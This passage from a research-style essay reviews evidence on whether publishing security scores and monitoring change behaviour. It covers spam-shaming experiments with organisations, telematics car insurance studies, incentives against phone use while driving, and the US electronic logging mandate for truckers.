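There is better evidence that some organisations were paying attention. The effect was larger for networks that had sent more spam before the rankings, as we would expect if they wanted to get off the list. The chief security officer of a medical centre told the researchers that when the centre first topped the rankings, staff found that one user's account had sent thousands of messages. They asked her to change her password, which stopped the spam immediately. The next month they found another user who had given away her login details.

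### Private and public reports in the United States

*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes the next experiment, in which the team randomly chose which of 7,919 US organisations would get a report. According to Brooks's *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, published by the university's business school, the team sorted the organisations into groups of three, matched by industry and size. One organisation in each group received no report. Another received a private email with its spam volume, some of the IP addresses responsible, and its rank among its peers. The third received a similar report, which added that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

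Over the following six months, organisations that received private reports did not reduce their spam compared with those that received no report. Most organisations with public reports didn't either, but among them, the quarter that had sent the most spam cut it by a third. According to Whinston, the smaller spammers thought the amounts too minor to worry about. Technology companies and service organisations such as banks, hospitals and universities responded most.

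Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that publicity itself matters, because both groups got much the same information about themselves but only one group's information was public. But the effect appeared only among heavy spammers, a subgroup of about 660 organisations if the three groups were equal in size. He and colleagues used machine learning to look for differences between organisations, and anyone who searches enough subgroups will find one that improved by chance. However, heavy spammers are an obvious subgroup to check, and the SpamRankings.net results had already suggested looking at them.

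He and colleagues also found that organisations reacted to what happened to others in their industry. If some of the organisations that heard nothing cut their spam because a competitor's figures were public, the experiment understates the effect of publicity. This would be a bigger problem in a small industry where companies all watch each other, as AI developers do.

### Scores by email in Asia

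The third experiment covered phishing websites as well as spam. These are fake pages that trick visitors into giving away passwords and bank details. Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, in *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, studied 1,262 firms, most in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan. They randomly chose half to receive emails in July, September and November 2017. Each email gave the firm's spam and phishing figures, its rank among its peers, and a link to its page on cybeRatings, a public site where visitors could look up other firms.

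The overall score combined separate rankings of spam and phishing. In a ranking of *n* firms, the *k*th-worst firm got *n* + 1 − *k* points, and a firm's score was the sum of its points from all the rankings, so a high score meant poor security. This method is simple, but a difference of one place in a ranking is always worth one point, whether the two firms differ by ten messages or ten million.

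Of the 631 chosen firms, 565 received at least one email. Their spam, as measured by the CBL, fell by about 13% relative to matched firms that received none, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 24%. A second blocklist showed no effect. Only about 40% of the firms had any spam on the CBL before the experiment. When Zhuang and colleagues compared only the firms with a spam problem to their matches, they found that CBL spam fell by about 35%, close to the one-third fall among heavy spammers in the US.

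The main result is sensitive to the constant that the researchers added to every firm's spam volume before taking logs, since zero has no logarithm. Zhuang and colleagues added 1, and the result was significant at the 5% level. An earlier version of the study, *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), added 0.01 and estimated a larger fall of about 18%, but this was significant only at the 10% level.

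The effect also seems to fade. Spam fell by about 15% after the first email and 16% after the second, but only 7% after the third, a drop indistinguishable from zero. Zhuang and colleagues think the firms stopped paying attention. They may be right, but the data end in December, so firms had little time to act on the November email.

Publishing the scores had no overall effect on phishing sites. The number of sites fell among firms that were neither internet providers nor web hosts, but the result was only marginally significant. Hosting companies have less reason to act because a phishing site's operator may be a paying customer. The test was also weak, since only 124 firms hosted any phishing site during the study.

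Many treated firms never saw their scores. About 41.5% of those that received an email opened one. Zhuang and colleagues report that 7.08% of firms visited the website, but this seems to be an average over treated and untreated firms. If so, about 80 firms visited, or 14% of those that received an email.

Low uptake dilutes the estimate. The 13% is the average effect of sending the emails, including to firms that ignored them. If an unopened email does nothing, the whole effect comes from the 41.5% of firms that opened one. Dividing the coefficient of −0.135 by 0.415 gives −0.325, or about 28% less spam among those firms. (The true figure may be lower, because the tracking software missed some openings.)

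This calculation is valid because the emails went to randomly chosen firms. Comparing firms that opened them with firms that didn't would reintroduce selection bias, since a firm that reads security warnings may well be more careful already. Choi and colleagues found larger effects among firms that opened an email, and larger still among those that visited the site, but selection may explain some of the difference because firms chose whether to do either.

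Unlike the US experiment, this one can't separate the effect of publicity from that of information, because every treated firm got both. The publicity may also have been slight, since the emails may have reached only operating staff, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge, and not the firms' customers or investors.

### Private warnings and insurers' alerts

Other studies of private warnings have had mixed results. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Private and Public Information Disclosure to Improve Cybersecurity*, Tuttobene (2018) studied IP spoofing, the sending of internet traffic with a false source address. Attackers use it to overwhelm websites without revealing where the traffic comes from. Network operators can install filters against it, but the filters protect other people's networks, so operators have little incentive to install them.

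Tuttobene assigned 99 networks without filters to three groups, country by country. Operators of 30 networks received a private email. Operators of another 37 received the same email, and Tuttobene also sent the website listing those networks to security bloggers, operators' groups and computer emergency teams. Tuttobene did not contact operators of the other 32. Operators then installed filters on four networks in the private group (13%), six in the public group (16%) and none in the third group.

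If the notices had no effect and every network acted independently, the chance that all ten repairs would fall among the notified networks would be about 1.6%. So the notices probably helped, though networks in the same country are not really independent. Ten repairs are far too few to show whether public notices work better than private ones. Someone also posted the website to an operators' group in a country that should have had only private notices, so the two groups were not fully separate. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns that recipients may find out about each other in this way, on social media or through a shared service provider.

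Private warnings seem to work much better from some senders than from others. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) randomly varied the sender, medium and wording of notices to the owners of 4,754 misconfigured websites. When computer scientists sent emails about a privacy issue, 33.9% of owners fixed the fault. When a legal research group sent letters describing the same kind of fault as a legal compliance problem, 76.3% did. A private report from a university may fail because the recipient doesn't trust it or sees no consequence in ignoring it.

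Without a comparison group, even a useless warning can look effective. Vallet and Monnier's *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) assessed the visible security of 129 shipping and port organisations in March 2026. They sent private reports covering 43 of the organisations' domains, then checked again in November. By then, 52% of the serious faults had gone at organisations that got a report, compared with 54% at the others. The recipients weren't chosen at random, and with only 79 faults to compare, the study could have missed an effect of 20 percentage points in either direction. Still, a rater that checked only the organisations it had warned could have reported that about half of their serious faults disappeared after its warnings.

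Insurers have a closer relationship with the companies they warn. Some scan their customers when a new weakness becomes known and alert those that have it. Gallagher Re reported in 2023 that even the most effective of these schemes got an active response from fewer than 25% of customers, but it gave no method for the figure. It still considers the alerts worthwhile because they are quick and can directly reduce claims. But if 25% of customers responded and each halved its risk of a claim, total claims would fall by only about 12.5%, assuming that these customers were no riskier than the rest.

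### A model in which nobody buys the rating

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022), a Bank of Canada working paper, also makes a theoretical case that ratings raise spending on security. It models competing firms, their clients and an attacker. A firm invests an amount *s* in security, the attacker makes an effort *a*, and the attack succeeds with probability *a*/(*a* + *s*). The attacker also chooses whether to hurt the clients by stealing their money or the firm by halting its work with ransomware.

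If clients can't see how much a firm invests in security, the firm can't charge them for it. The attacker therefore makes all the losses fall on clients, firms invest nothing, and every attack succeeds. If clients can see the investment, they will pay for it, and firms invest the efficient amount. (Some attacks may still succeed, because stopping every one would cost too much.)

Now suppose firms can buy a rating that proves how much they invest. If the attacker still targeted only clients, a firm could win business by investing more and buying a rating to prove it. To prevent this, the attacker shifts some of the losses onto firms, until no firm finds a rating worth buying. Firms then invest to avoid their own losses, so the availability of ratings improves security even though nobody buys one.

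The size of the improvement depends on the price. Let *c* be the cost of a unit of security and *κ* the extra cost of having that unit rated. When security is expensive enough that some attacks succeed even if clients see everything, the share of losses that falls on clients is

ℓ = √(*κ*/(*c* + *κ*))

and firms invest (1 − ℓ)² of the efficient amount. If the rating adds 10% to the cost of security, ℓ is 0.30 and firms invest 49% of the efficient amount. If it doubles the cost, ℓ is 0.71 and they invest only 9%.

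Security scores don't fit the model's assumptions very well. In the model, a rating reveals a firm's investment perfectly, whereas an internet scan misses most of what happens inside a company. Firms in the model also choose whether to pay for a rating, but Bitsight scores companies that never asked for one. This second difference could help, because in the model a perfect score that cost the firm nothing would let clients see its investment, and firms would then invest the efficient amount. The result also depends on clients choosing firms by their security, and in the Asian experiment few clients may have known that the scores existed. Ahnert and colleagues find that either a legal minimum for security investment or a rule that makes firms bear their clients' losses would lead firms to invest the efficient amount without ratings.

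### Spam and breaches

Publicity reduced spam among the heaviest spammers, but none of these experiments measured breaches. Whinston hoped that organisations would clean the infected machines, or suspect that they probably had other problems too and improve their security generally. Some may have done so. The medical centre's staff made a real fix by changing a password, but a month later another user had given hers away. An organisation could also improve its rank without removing the infections, by blocking outgoing email from ordinary office computers.

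Spam is also an imperfect sign of infection. Choi and colleagues found that bots had infected 55.8% of the spamming addresses in their 2017 CBL data. They counted 1,048,575 addresses, exactly the number that fits in an Excel sheet below a header row, so they may have looked at only part of the list. Gallagher Re found that botnet data did not improve predictions of insurance claims, which is another reason not to assume that less spam means fewer losses.

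Measuring breaches directly would have taken a far larger experiment. If the US organisations had incidents at the 2.35% yearly rate that Marsh McLennan found among its clients, each of the three groups of about 2,640 would have had about 62 incidents a year. If publicity had cut incidents by a third among the heaviest-spamming quarter, and that quarter was no riskier than the rest, the public group would have had about 5 fewer. Chance alone would often make two groups of that size differ by 10 or more.

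## Separating safer drivers from safer driving: opt-in monitoring by a car insurer

Car insurers, unlike the spam experiments, have a record of the harm itself, because customers who crash file claims. A large insurer has enough customers to detect small changes in how often they file. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, used one American insurer's records to work out why drivers who accept a telematics device have fewer accidents. They divided the gap in accident rates into a selection effect (safer drivers are more likely to accept the device) and an incentive effect (drivers are more careful while monitored).

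The insurer, which the paper does not name, agreed to publication whatever the results. Its data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, when it introduced the first major monitoring programme in the US industry. Jin and Vasserman kept only policies with one driver and one car, so that the policyholder was also the driver. They counted liability claims, which arise when a driver is at least partly at fault in an accident involving someone else. These accidents are harder to hide from the insurer than hitting a wall, because the other driver may want compensation. The average driver filed 0.05 liability claims per six-month policy, or about one every ten years.

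### How the programme worked

The insurer offered monitoring only when a new customer signed up. It told customers which habits would count against them (driving a lot, driving at night, speeding and braking hard) but not how it would turn these into a price. Customers who agreed got an average of 4.6% off their first six months, however they drove. They received a small device by post, plugged it into the car, and had until the end of the fifth month to record 100 to 150 days of driving. They could look up their trips online, and the insurer sent them reminders by text message and phone notification. The device could beep when it recorded a bad habit.

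The insurer then reduced the recordings to one score, with higher numbers for worse driving, and used it to set the price at renewal. On average, monitored drivers got a further 7% off, though those with the worst scores paid more. The discount continued at later renewals, after monitoring had stopped. Before any discounts, customers who declined the device paid the same price as those who accepted it.

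### Running the comparison backwards

During the first six months, monitored drivers filed fewer claims than unmonitored ones. That gap combines the effect of monitoring on how people drive with differences in who signed up, since careful drivers have more reason to expect a good score and enroll.

Monitoring started almost as soon as a customer joined, so the insurer had no earlier claims data to compare. Jin and Vasserman instead compared each driver's claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims in the year after it ended. If the device had been making people drive more safely, their claims should have risen once it was gone.

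Jin and Vasserman then subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. This is difference-in-differences, except that the treatment comes first and the untreated period second. Their regression is

*C*ᵢₜ = α + τ*m*ᵢ + ω*post*ₜ + θ(*m*ᵢ × *post*ₜ) + β*x*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

*C*ᵢₜ is the number of claims that driver *i* filed in six-month period *t*. *m*ᵢ is 1 for drivers who finished monitoring and 0 for everyone else, and *post*ₜ is 0 in the first period and 1 in the two periods after it. *x* is the set of facts the insurer uses in pricing, such as age, car, location and accident record, and β is the set of weights on them. The last term, ε, is what the other terms don't explain, which for accidents is mostly luck.

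For unmonitored drivers, α is the level of claims in the first period and ω is the change after it. The term τ is the gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers while the device is in the car, and it is negative if monitored drivers file fewer claims. The term θ is the additional change, beyond ω, in monitored drivers' claims when the device comes out, so a positive θ means that monitoring had been reducing their claims.

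The simplest version of the regression leaves out *x*. Its coefficients are α = 0.045, τ = −0.013, ω = −0.001 and θ = 0.008, which give these average claims per driver:

| | First six months | Each later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored drivers | 0.032 | 0.039 | +0.007 |
| Unmonitored drivers | 0.045 | 0.044 | −0.001 |
| Gap between them | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Monitored drivers lost more than half of their advantage after the device was removed. The main estimate, which includes the pricing facts and is based on about 756,000 drivers, is θ = 0.009.

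### Dividing the gap

Jin and Vasserman also compared the two groups in the first period alone, adjusting for the same facts, and found a gap of 0.014 claims. The incentive effect accounts for 0.009 of this gap (64%) and the selection effect for the remaining 0.005 (36%). An insurer that attributed the whole gap to its device would overstate the device's benefit by more than half.

The 64% is imprecise. The standard error of θ is 0.001, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.011, which is 50% to 79% of 0.014. The regression that produced θ also gives a first-period gap of 0.012 instead of 0.014, which would raise the incentive share to 75%. The two gaps may differ because that regression covers only drivers who stayed with the insurer for 18 months. Under either estimate, at least half of the gap seems to come from behaviour.

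Three estimates of the selection effect all indicate that safer drivers were more likely to join, but they differ in size. In the later periods, monitored drivers continued to file 0.004 to 0.005 fewer claims than unmonitored ones, or about 11% fewer. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, they filed 22% fewer in the first period after monitoring, and Jin and Vasserman's full model of how drivers choose insurance gives 21%.

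The paper's best-known figure, that drivers become 30% safer under monitoring, is an estimate for a fully monitored six-month period. Monitored drivers actually filed 0.009 fewer claims than the roughly 0.039 they would otherwise have filed, a reduction of 23%. But the average driver who finished monitoring in the first period had the device in the car for only 142 days of the six months, or about 78% of the time. If people drove more safely only on those days, monitoring them for the whole period would have reduced claims by 0.23 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 29.5%.

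This scaling assumes that a sixth month of monitoring would work as well as the first five. Jin and Vasserman checked this assumption with a second regression that uses differences in how long drivers had the device. Some drivers finished late, mainly because of faulty devices and postal delays, according to managers at the insurer. The longer the device was in the car during the first period, the more claims rose afterwards, and the estimate for a fully monitored period was 29.6%.

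### What the score revealed

The programme also gave each monitored driver a score, which predicted later claims. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average filed 29% more claims (roughly 0.050 instead of 0.039) in the first renewal period, when the device was no longer in the car. The fifth of drivers with the best scores filed 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores filed 40% more.

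The 29% figure is adjusted for age, car, accident record and the other pricing facts, so the score gave the insurer new information. Also adjusting for the claims that drivers had filed since joining made little difference. An insurer can learn quite a lot about a driver from a few months of braking and speeding data, but little from a year without a claim, because claims are so rare. Still, at least 95% of the drivers who scored one standard deviation worse than average would file no liability claim in the next six months.

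The score was predictive even though drivers were on their best behaviour while they earned it. It would still rank drivers correctly if they all improved by the same amount, but the riskiest drivers cut back most on harsh driving while the device was on, according to a year-long randomised experiment by an insurer and a large Asian car rental firm (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025, *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*). This made them look more like the safe drivers. An insurer that ignored the effect could more than double the share of drivers it put in the wrong risk class, and would do worse than one that relied on ordinary customer profiles.

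The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues describe the mistake of treating monitored driving as a person's normal driving. Jin and Vasserman measured how often people with each score later crashed when no longer monitored, so their 29% already reflects any information lost because risky drivers drove more safely while monitored. To know what its scores mean, a rater likewise has to compare them with harm that occurs outside the measurement.

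### Why the extra safety disappeared

After the monitoring period, drivers' scores were final and their discounts continued regardless of how they drove, so they had no extra incentive to drive carefully. They still had the same reasons to avoid a crash as before monitoring, including a surcharge of 10% to 50% after a claim.

According to Jin and Vasserman, the programme works through reputation. Drivers take care for a few months to convince the insurer that they will drive safely later. The insurer rewards this care only to the extent that it predicts claims after the device is removed. This helps explain why claims fell by 23% but the renewal discount averaged only 7%. Most of the extra safety was temporary, so the insurer had no reason to keep paying for it.

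The discount may not have been the only cause of the safer driving. The device also beeped, and people often behave differently when they know someone is watching. Jin and Vasserman can't separate these influences from the discount. In comments for a US Federal Trade Commission conference, *Discussion of "Buying Data from Consumers"*, Collard-Wexler (2019) listed nudges and drivers' beliefs about what the data was for as other possible causes, and noted that we know little about which effects last. If the beeps caused most of the improvement, a rater that only sends scores to customers and insurers would achieve much less.

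The effect's disappearance once monitoring ended is a reason to keep measuring in any rating system. A company that keeps its certificate after passing one audit is like a driver who keeps the discount after the device is removed. Under a continuous rating, the company always has another score to earn. But no one in this study drove with the device for years, so the study can't show that the effect would last that long. In the Asian spam experiment, the emails seemed to lose their effect by the third round, even though the scores were still being updated.

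### Other explanations for the rise in claims

Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Jin and Vasserman had no earlier data to check this, so they ran placebo tests on later periods, pretending that monitoring had ended one, two or three periods after the first. No one had a device during the periods tested, so the estimates should be close to zero. They were −0.001, 0.000 and −0.001, none distinguishable from zero.

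The placebo tests can't rule out another cause specific to the first six months. For example, some people might have signed up for monitoring because they were between jobs and expected to drive very little for a while. Their claims would rise when they went back to work, with or without a device, and the rise would appear in the regression as an incentive effect. The results on duration make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because parcel delays are unrelated to drivers' plans for the year.

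The score penalised high mileage, so people may also have driven less because of the device. The regression can't separate this from safer driving, because it counts claims per six months, not per mile. Either change would reduce the insurer's claims, but only safer driving lowers the risk per mile. Jin and Vasserman's 2019 draft cites a study by Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu of driving data from a US monitoring programme, which found that monitoring reduced several dangerous habits but not the distance driven. If the same was true here, most of the effect came from safer driving.

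Dropouts could also distort the result. Of the drivers who started monitoring, 27% didn't finish, and nearly all of these left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. Jin and Vasserman count them as unmonitored. This would distort the result if people quit because they had crashed, but of more than 10,000 claims by monitored drivers, only 13 came within a week of the driver dropping out. When Jin and Vasserman included everyone who had started, the effect, adjusted for time monitored, was larger. They accept that the result would still be distorted if some people left because they found they couldn't drive any better, since those who stayed would be the ones who could.

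Collard-Wexler also questioned the restriction to drivers who stayed with the insurer before and after monitoring ended, which removed 46% of the data. A driver who crashes in the first period faces a higher price and may leave, so the drivers who remain have a better first-period record than the full group. This happens in both groups being compared, and it would bias θ only if it happened more in one than the other. Jin and Vasserman's paper includes a check that requires drivers to stay for two periods instead of three.

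If some drivers kept driving better after monitoring ended, the estimates would be biased the other way, because the later periods would include part of the incentive effect and the regression would attribute it to selection. Jin and Vasserman tested for such learning using drivers' speeding violations from before they joined and could not reject the hypothesis of no learning. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, most drivers kept some of the improvement, but others drove more dangerously afterwards than they otherwise would have. The placebo tests would miss a permanent improvement because it would lower claims by the same amount in every later period. The incentive effect may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.009 and the selection effect smaller, unless the drivers who got worse outweighed those who improved.

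These results don't show how the device would affect people who refused it. Jin and Vasserman found no systematic difference in its effect across types of monitored driver, but all of those drivers had volunteered. People who know they can't or won't change how they drive have less reason to sign up, so Jin and Vasserman expect the average effect across all drivers to be smaller. Measuring that average requires a programme that assigns drivers to monitoring or makes it compulsory.

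### Why so few drivers joined

In the three Midwestern states where Jin and Vasserman studied demand in detail, about 15% of eligible new customers completed monitoring. At that rate, even a large effect on volunteers reduces total harm only slightly. If 15% of customers each file 0.009 fewer claims, claims among all eligible customers fall by about 3% during the first six months, and by less if we include later periods.

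Jin and Vasserman estimated how much each customer stood to gain from joining, to find out what kept people away. They used the discounts on offer, the customer's likely score and the prices at five competing insurers. The insurer had changed its sign-up discount over time, and some customers were ineligible because of their state or the age of their car. These differences helped show how people responded to the offer. Far fewer people joined than would have if only money mattered to them. The average driver behaved as if monitoring cost $93, or 12% of a year's premium.

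The $93 is about twice what the programme saved drivers in its first year. The percentages imply an annual premium of around $780, so 4.6% off the first six months and 7% off the next six would save about $45. The $93 covers everything the rest of the model leaves out: loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully, the bother of deciding, and any misunderstanding of the offer. It was lower for safer drivers, which made them even more likely than others to opt in. The risk of a disappointing score seems to have put off few people.

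Drivers were also slow to change insurers. The average driver gave up $284 a year by not taking a better offer elsewhere, so an insurer that offered a good deal on monitoring attracted few customers from its competitors.

Monitoring didn't spread to nearly all drivers, though in theory a few volunteers could be enough to draw in everyone else. Once the safest drivers have joined, the insurer knows that the rest are riskier than average and can charge them more, which gives the safest of those a reason to join, and so on until only the worst are left. But this insurer didn't raise its prices for unmonitored drivers. According to the model, its most profitable surcharge would have been only 2.7%, because a larger one would have sent customers to competitors. Because so many people declined for reasons other than bad driving, refusing the device was weak evidence of how dangerous a driver was.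 Turning down a voluntary rating may likewise be weak evidence of how risky a company is.

### Making the insurer share its scores

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme was worth $13.30 per driver per year across the market. Customers gained $11.60, the insurer's profit rose by $7.90, and competitors lost $6.20. Without the safer driving, the total would have been $4.80. Much of the value to an insurer of identifying safe drivers comes from taking good customers away from other companies.

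The insurer can do this because no competitor sees its scores. If monitoring shows that a driver is 30% safer than expected, a discount well below 30% may be enough to retain that customer, and the insurer keeps the rest of the savings. A regulator might want to make the insurer share its data so that competitors could offer these drivers a better price. Jin and Vasserman simulated such a rule and compared the results with those under the insurer's actual prices and under the prices that would maximise its profit.

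| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Most profitable prices with forced sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for signing up | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Drivers monitored, as a share of the market | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Gain to customers per driver per year, compared with actual prices | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |

If the insurer has to share drivers' scores, competitors offer bigger discounts to drivers with good scores, and the insurer has to match them at renewal. It can no longer recover the cost of a generous sign-up offer, so it cuts the offer. Fewer people then join the monitoring program, which reduces the safer driving that produced most of the benefit.

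But sharing reduces monitoring only compared with what it would be under the most profitable prices, which the insurer wasn't charging. Participation and customers' gains are both higher in the last column than they actually were. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary from the economics institute that issued the paper, states that banning private ownership of the data would severely weaken insurers' incentive to invest in monitoring, but doesn't mention this difference. The 2019 draft described "a large drop" in participation, but the 2021 figures show a fall of about a quarter, from 4.4% to 3.4%. The other main results (30%, 64%, $93 and $13.30) are the same in both versions. Jin's CV from September 2022 lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, but RePEc's *Shoshana Vasserman* page, which lists her publications,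 shows no version later than 2021.

The simulation also assumes that competitors have no monitoring programmes of their own, and that they trust and understand the scores they receive. Its reasoning depends on the insurer having to pay drivers to take part. Firms such as Bitsight scan companies without asking, so they would lose no volunteers by publishing every score. A rating built on data that companies choose to provide, such as the usage records in Trout and colleagues' plan for AI agents, could lose some of that data if whoever paid for it had to share it for free.

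## What monitoring does when drivers are assigned to it or required to accept it

All the monitored drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study had volunteered, so the 23% fall in their claims may not apply to people who would rather not be monitored. The ideal test would take ordinary drivers, monitor half of them at random and count crashes. Existing studies do only part of this. Some assign drivers at random but measure a proxy for crashes, such as hard braking or phone use. Others count crashes but rely on a law, or on the gradual spread of insurance programmes, to keep drivers' choices from biasing the comparison.

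### Paying drivers to put down their phones

*Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Delgado, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 2,020 customers of Progressive, a large US car insurer. All of them already used the insurer's monitoring app, which detects when a driver is handling a phone. The median participant handled a phone for 216 seconds per hour of driving. Phone use did not affect anyone's insurance price at the time.

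The trial lasted seven weeks in 2019 and had six groups. The control group got no feedback and no payment for using the phone less. Feedback was a weekly notification that compared the driver with similar customers. The delayed payment, a lump sum at the end of the trial, was $50 for drivers who used their phones as little as the best tenth of customers, $25 for others who did better than the median, and nothing for the rest. The weekly payment split the same $50 into instalments, and the app kept a running total of the money a driver had missed. The last group could earn twice as much. The table shows how each group's handheld phone use differed from the control group's, in seconds per hour of driving, with 95% confidence intervals.

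| Treatment | During the seven weeks | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | −22 (−51 to 6) | +14 (−23 to 51) |
| Delayed payment only | −18 (−46 to 10) | −1 (−36 to 34) |
| Feedback and delayed payment | −38 (−69 to −8) | −11 (−46 to 23) |
| Feedback and weekly payment | −56 (−87 to −26) | −10 (−44 to 23) |
| Feedback and doubled weekly payment | −42 (−72 to −13) | −12 (−45 to 22) |

The three groups that got both feedback and money cut their phone use by 15% to 21%. Feedback and a delayed payment may each have had a small effect on its own that the trial was too small to confirm. Their separate effects add up to 40 seconds, close to the 38 seconds for the two combined, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a reduction of 72 seconds. The table therefore doesn't really support the conclusion by Delgado and colleagues that neither changes behaviour on its own. The trial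 also can't show what weekly payments achieve alone, because every group that got them also got feedback.

Doubling the payment didn't help. No treatment changed phone use among the quarter of drivers who had used their phones most, although the next-heaviest quarter cut their use by 157 seconds an hour when they got feedback and the ordinary weekly payment. These subgroup results are exploratory, but a plausible explanation is that drivers had to beat the median to earn anything, and the heaviest users were probably too far from it to try. In the US spam experiment, by contrast, only the worst offenders responded.

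No group differed significantly from the control group over an average of 40 days after the feedback and payments stopped. The estimates for the three successful groups were all about 10 seconds below the control group's, so a little of the improvement may have lasted. In Lee, Li and Liu's experiment with an Asian car rental firm, most drivers kept some of their improvement, but that experiment lasted a year.

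Random assignment made the six groups comparable, but the participants may not represent drivers in general. All of them had already opted in to monitoring, and only 12% of the 17,663 customers Progressive invited joined the trial. Because the app also recorded the control group, the trial measured the effect of adding feedback and payments to monitoring, not the effect of monitoring itself.

The outcome, phone handling, was also a proxy, since the researchers had no crash data. Delgado and colleagues cite research in which looking away from the road for five seconds, about as long as it takes to read or send a text, raises the risk of a crash almost ninefold. The best treatment reduced handling by 21%, from about 264 seconds an hour to 208. Even if drivers faced nine times the normal risk whenever they handled a phone, which is surely too high, that reduction would lower crashes by only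 about 8%.

Trials use proxies because crashes are rare. At the claim rate in Jin and Vasserman's data, a group of 340 drivers would file about five liability claims in seven weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in claims, a trial would need at least 7,000 drivers in each group for six months. *FEEDBACK trial* describes a planned randomised trial that would measure crashes themselves. The trial would offer young drivers personalised feedback and payments through a phone app that records speeding, harsh braking and harsh acceleration.

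A more recent study, *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety* (Kontaxi, Sideris and colleagues, 2025), has a weaker design. It followed 86 drivers through a period of feedback and then a period in which they competed in challenges for rewards. Because the rewards came second, a simple comparison of the two periods would also reflect the season, growing familiarity with the telematics app and anything else that changed. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app.

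### Monitoring as a condition of the job

Truck drivers often have no choice about monitoring, because their employer installs the device. The results then don't depend on which drivers volunteer, but other kinds of selection remain. The company still chooses when to install the device, and may do so after an unusually bad year, when crashes would probably have fallen the next year anyway. Reckless drivers may also quit, which improves the company's record even if they crash just as often in their next job.

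*Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (Reimers and Shiller, 2018) cites a case study of a trucking company that reduced accidents 68% by monitoring its drivers. A single case like this is poor evidence of what monitoring does in general, for the reasons above and because companies are keener to publicise successes than failures.

A law that makes every company install a device at once is much more informative, and the United States passed one for trucks. Federal rules limit truck drivers to 14 hours of work a day to reduce fatigue, which by one estimate plays a part in up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes (Congressional Research Service, *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers*, 2020). Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, nearly all drivers had to use an electronic logging device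 instead, and strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018.

In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) used difference-in-differences to study the law's effects. Their data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The comparison group was eight very large trucking companies that had installed the devices years earlier, so the law changed little for them. The law most affected small companies, many of them a single driver with one truck.

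Drivers did obey the hours rules more often. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MHL News article by the three researchers about an earlier version of the study, reports that inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections of single-truck businesses before the law, 8.0% under light enforcement, and 6.0% under strict enforcement. The rate then levelled off, perhaps because inspections were rare enough that some drivers still risked a violation. Across all trucking companies, the share of inspections with an hours violation fell from 6% to 2.5%, according to the trade site Supply Chain Dive.

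Crashes did not fall. Comparing the same months of 2017 and 2018, weekly crashes rose by 11.6% among single-truck businesses and by about as much among companies with two to six trucks. They dropped slightly at the large companies, but chance could explain the drop. Small companies might have had more crashes because there were more of them or because they hauled more freight, so the researchers adjusted for company registrations and a national index of freight spending. After these adjustments, small companies still showed no improvement relative to the large ones, and there was some evidence that they had got worse.

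Comparing the same months matters because light enforcement ran from mid-December to the end of March, when the roads are at their worst. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD Mandate Actually Increases Accidents Unsafe Driving Behavior Says Report* gives raw averages for all trucks of 1,717 crashes a week before the law, 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Without adjusting for the season, the law appears to have caused a surge that later went away.

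### Why safer hours did not mean fewer crashes

Scott and colleagues attribute this to offence displacement, a criminology term for people committing a different offence when they can no longer get away with the first. Most long-distance truck drivers earn more when they cover more miles. Drivers who used to work a few illegal hours lost that income when the device began recording their hours, but they could recover some of it by driving faster, which the device did nothing to discourage.

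Unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding, tailgating and frequent lane changes, fit this account. Among single-truck businesses, they rose about 43%, from 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 to 356 a week in the same months of 2018. They rose 18.6% at companies with two to six trucks and 6.5% at the large ones. The smallest companies, which had broken the hours rules most often, therefore changed the most on both measures. These are raw counts, which also rise when there are more trucks on the road. The final study's estimates for single-truck businesses, summarised in University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, are 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more unsafe-driving violations.

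More policing of speeding probably doesn't explain the rise in violations, because the large companies' trucks used the same roads and their violations barely rose. Freight demand is harder to rule out. If more work was available in 2018, independent drivers had more reason to rush than employees of large companies did, with or without the device. A national freight index can't fully correct for that, because the same rise in demand would affect the two groups differently.

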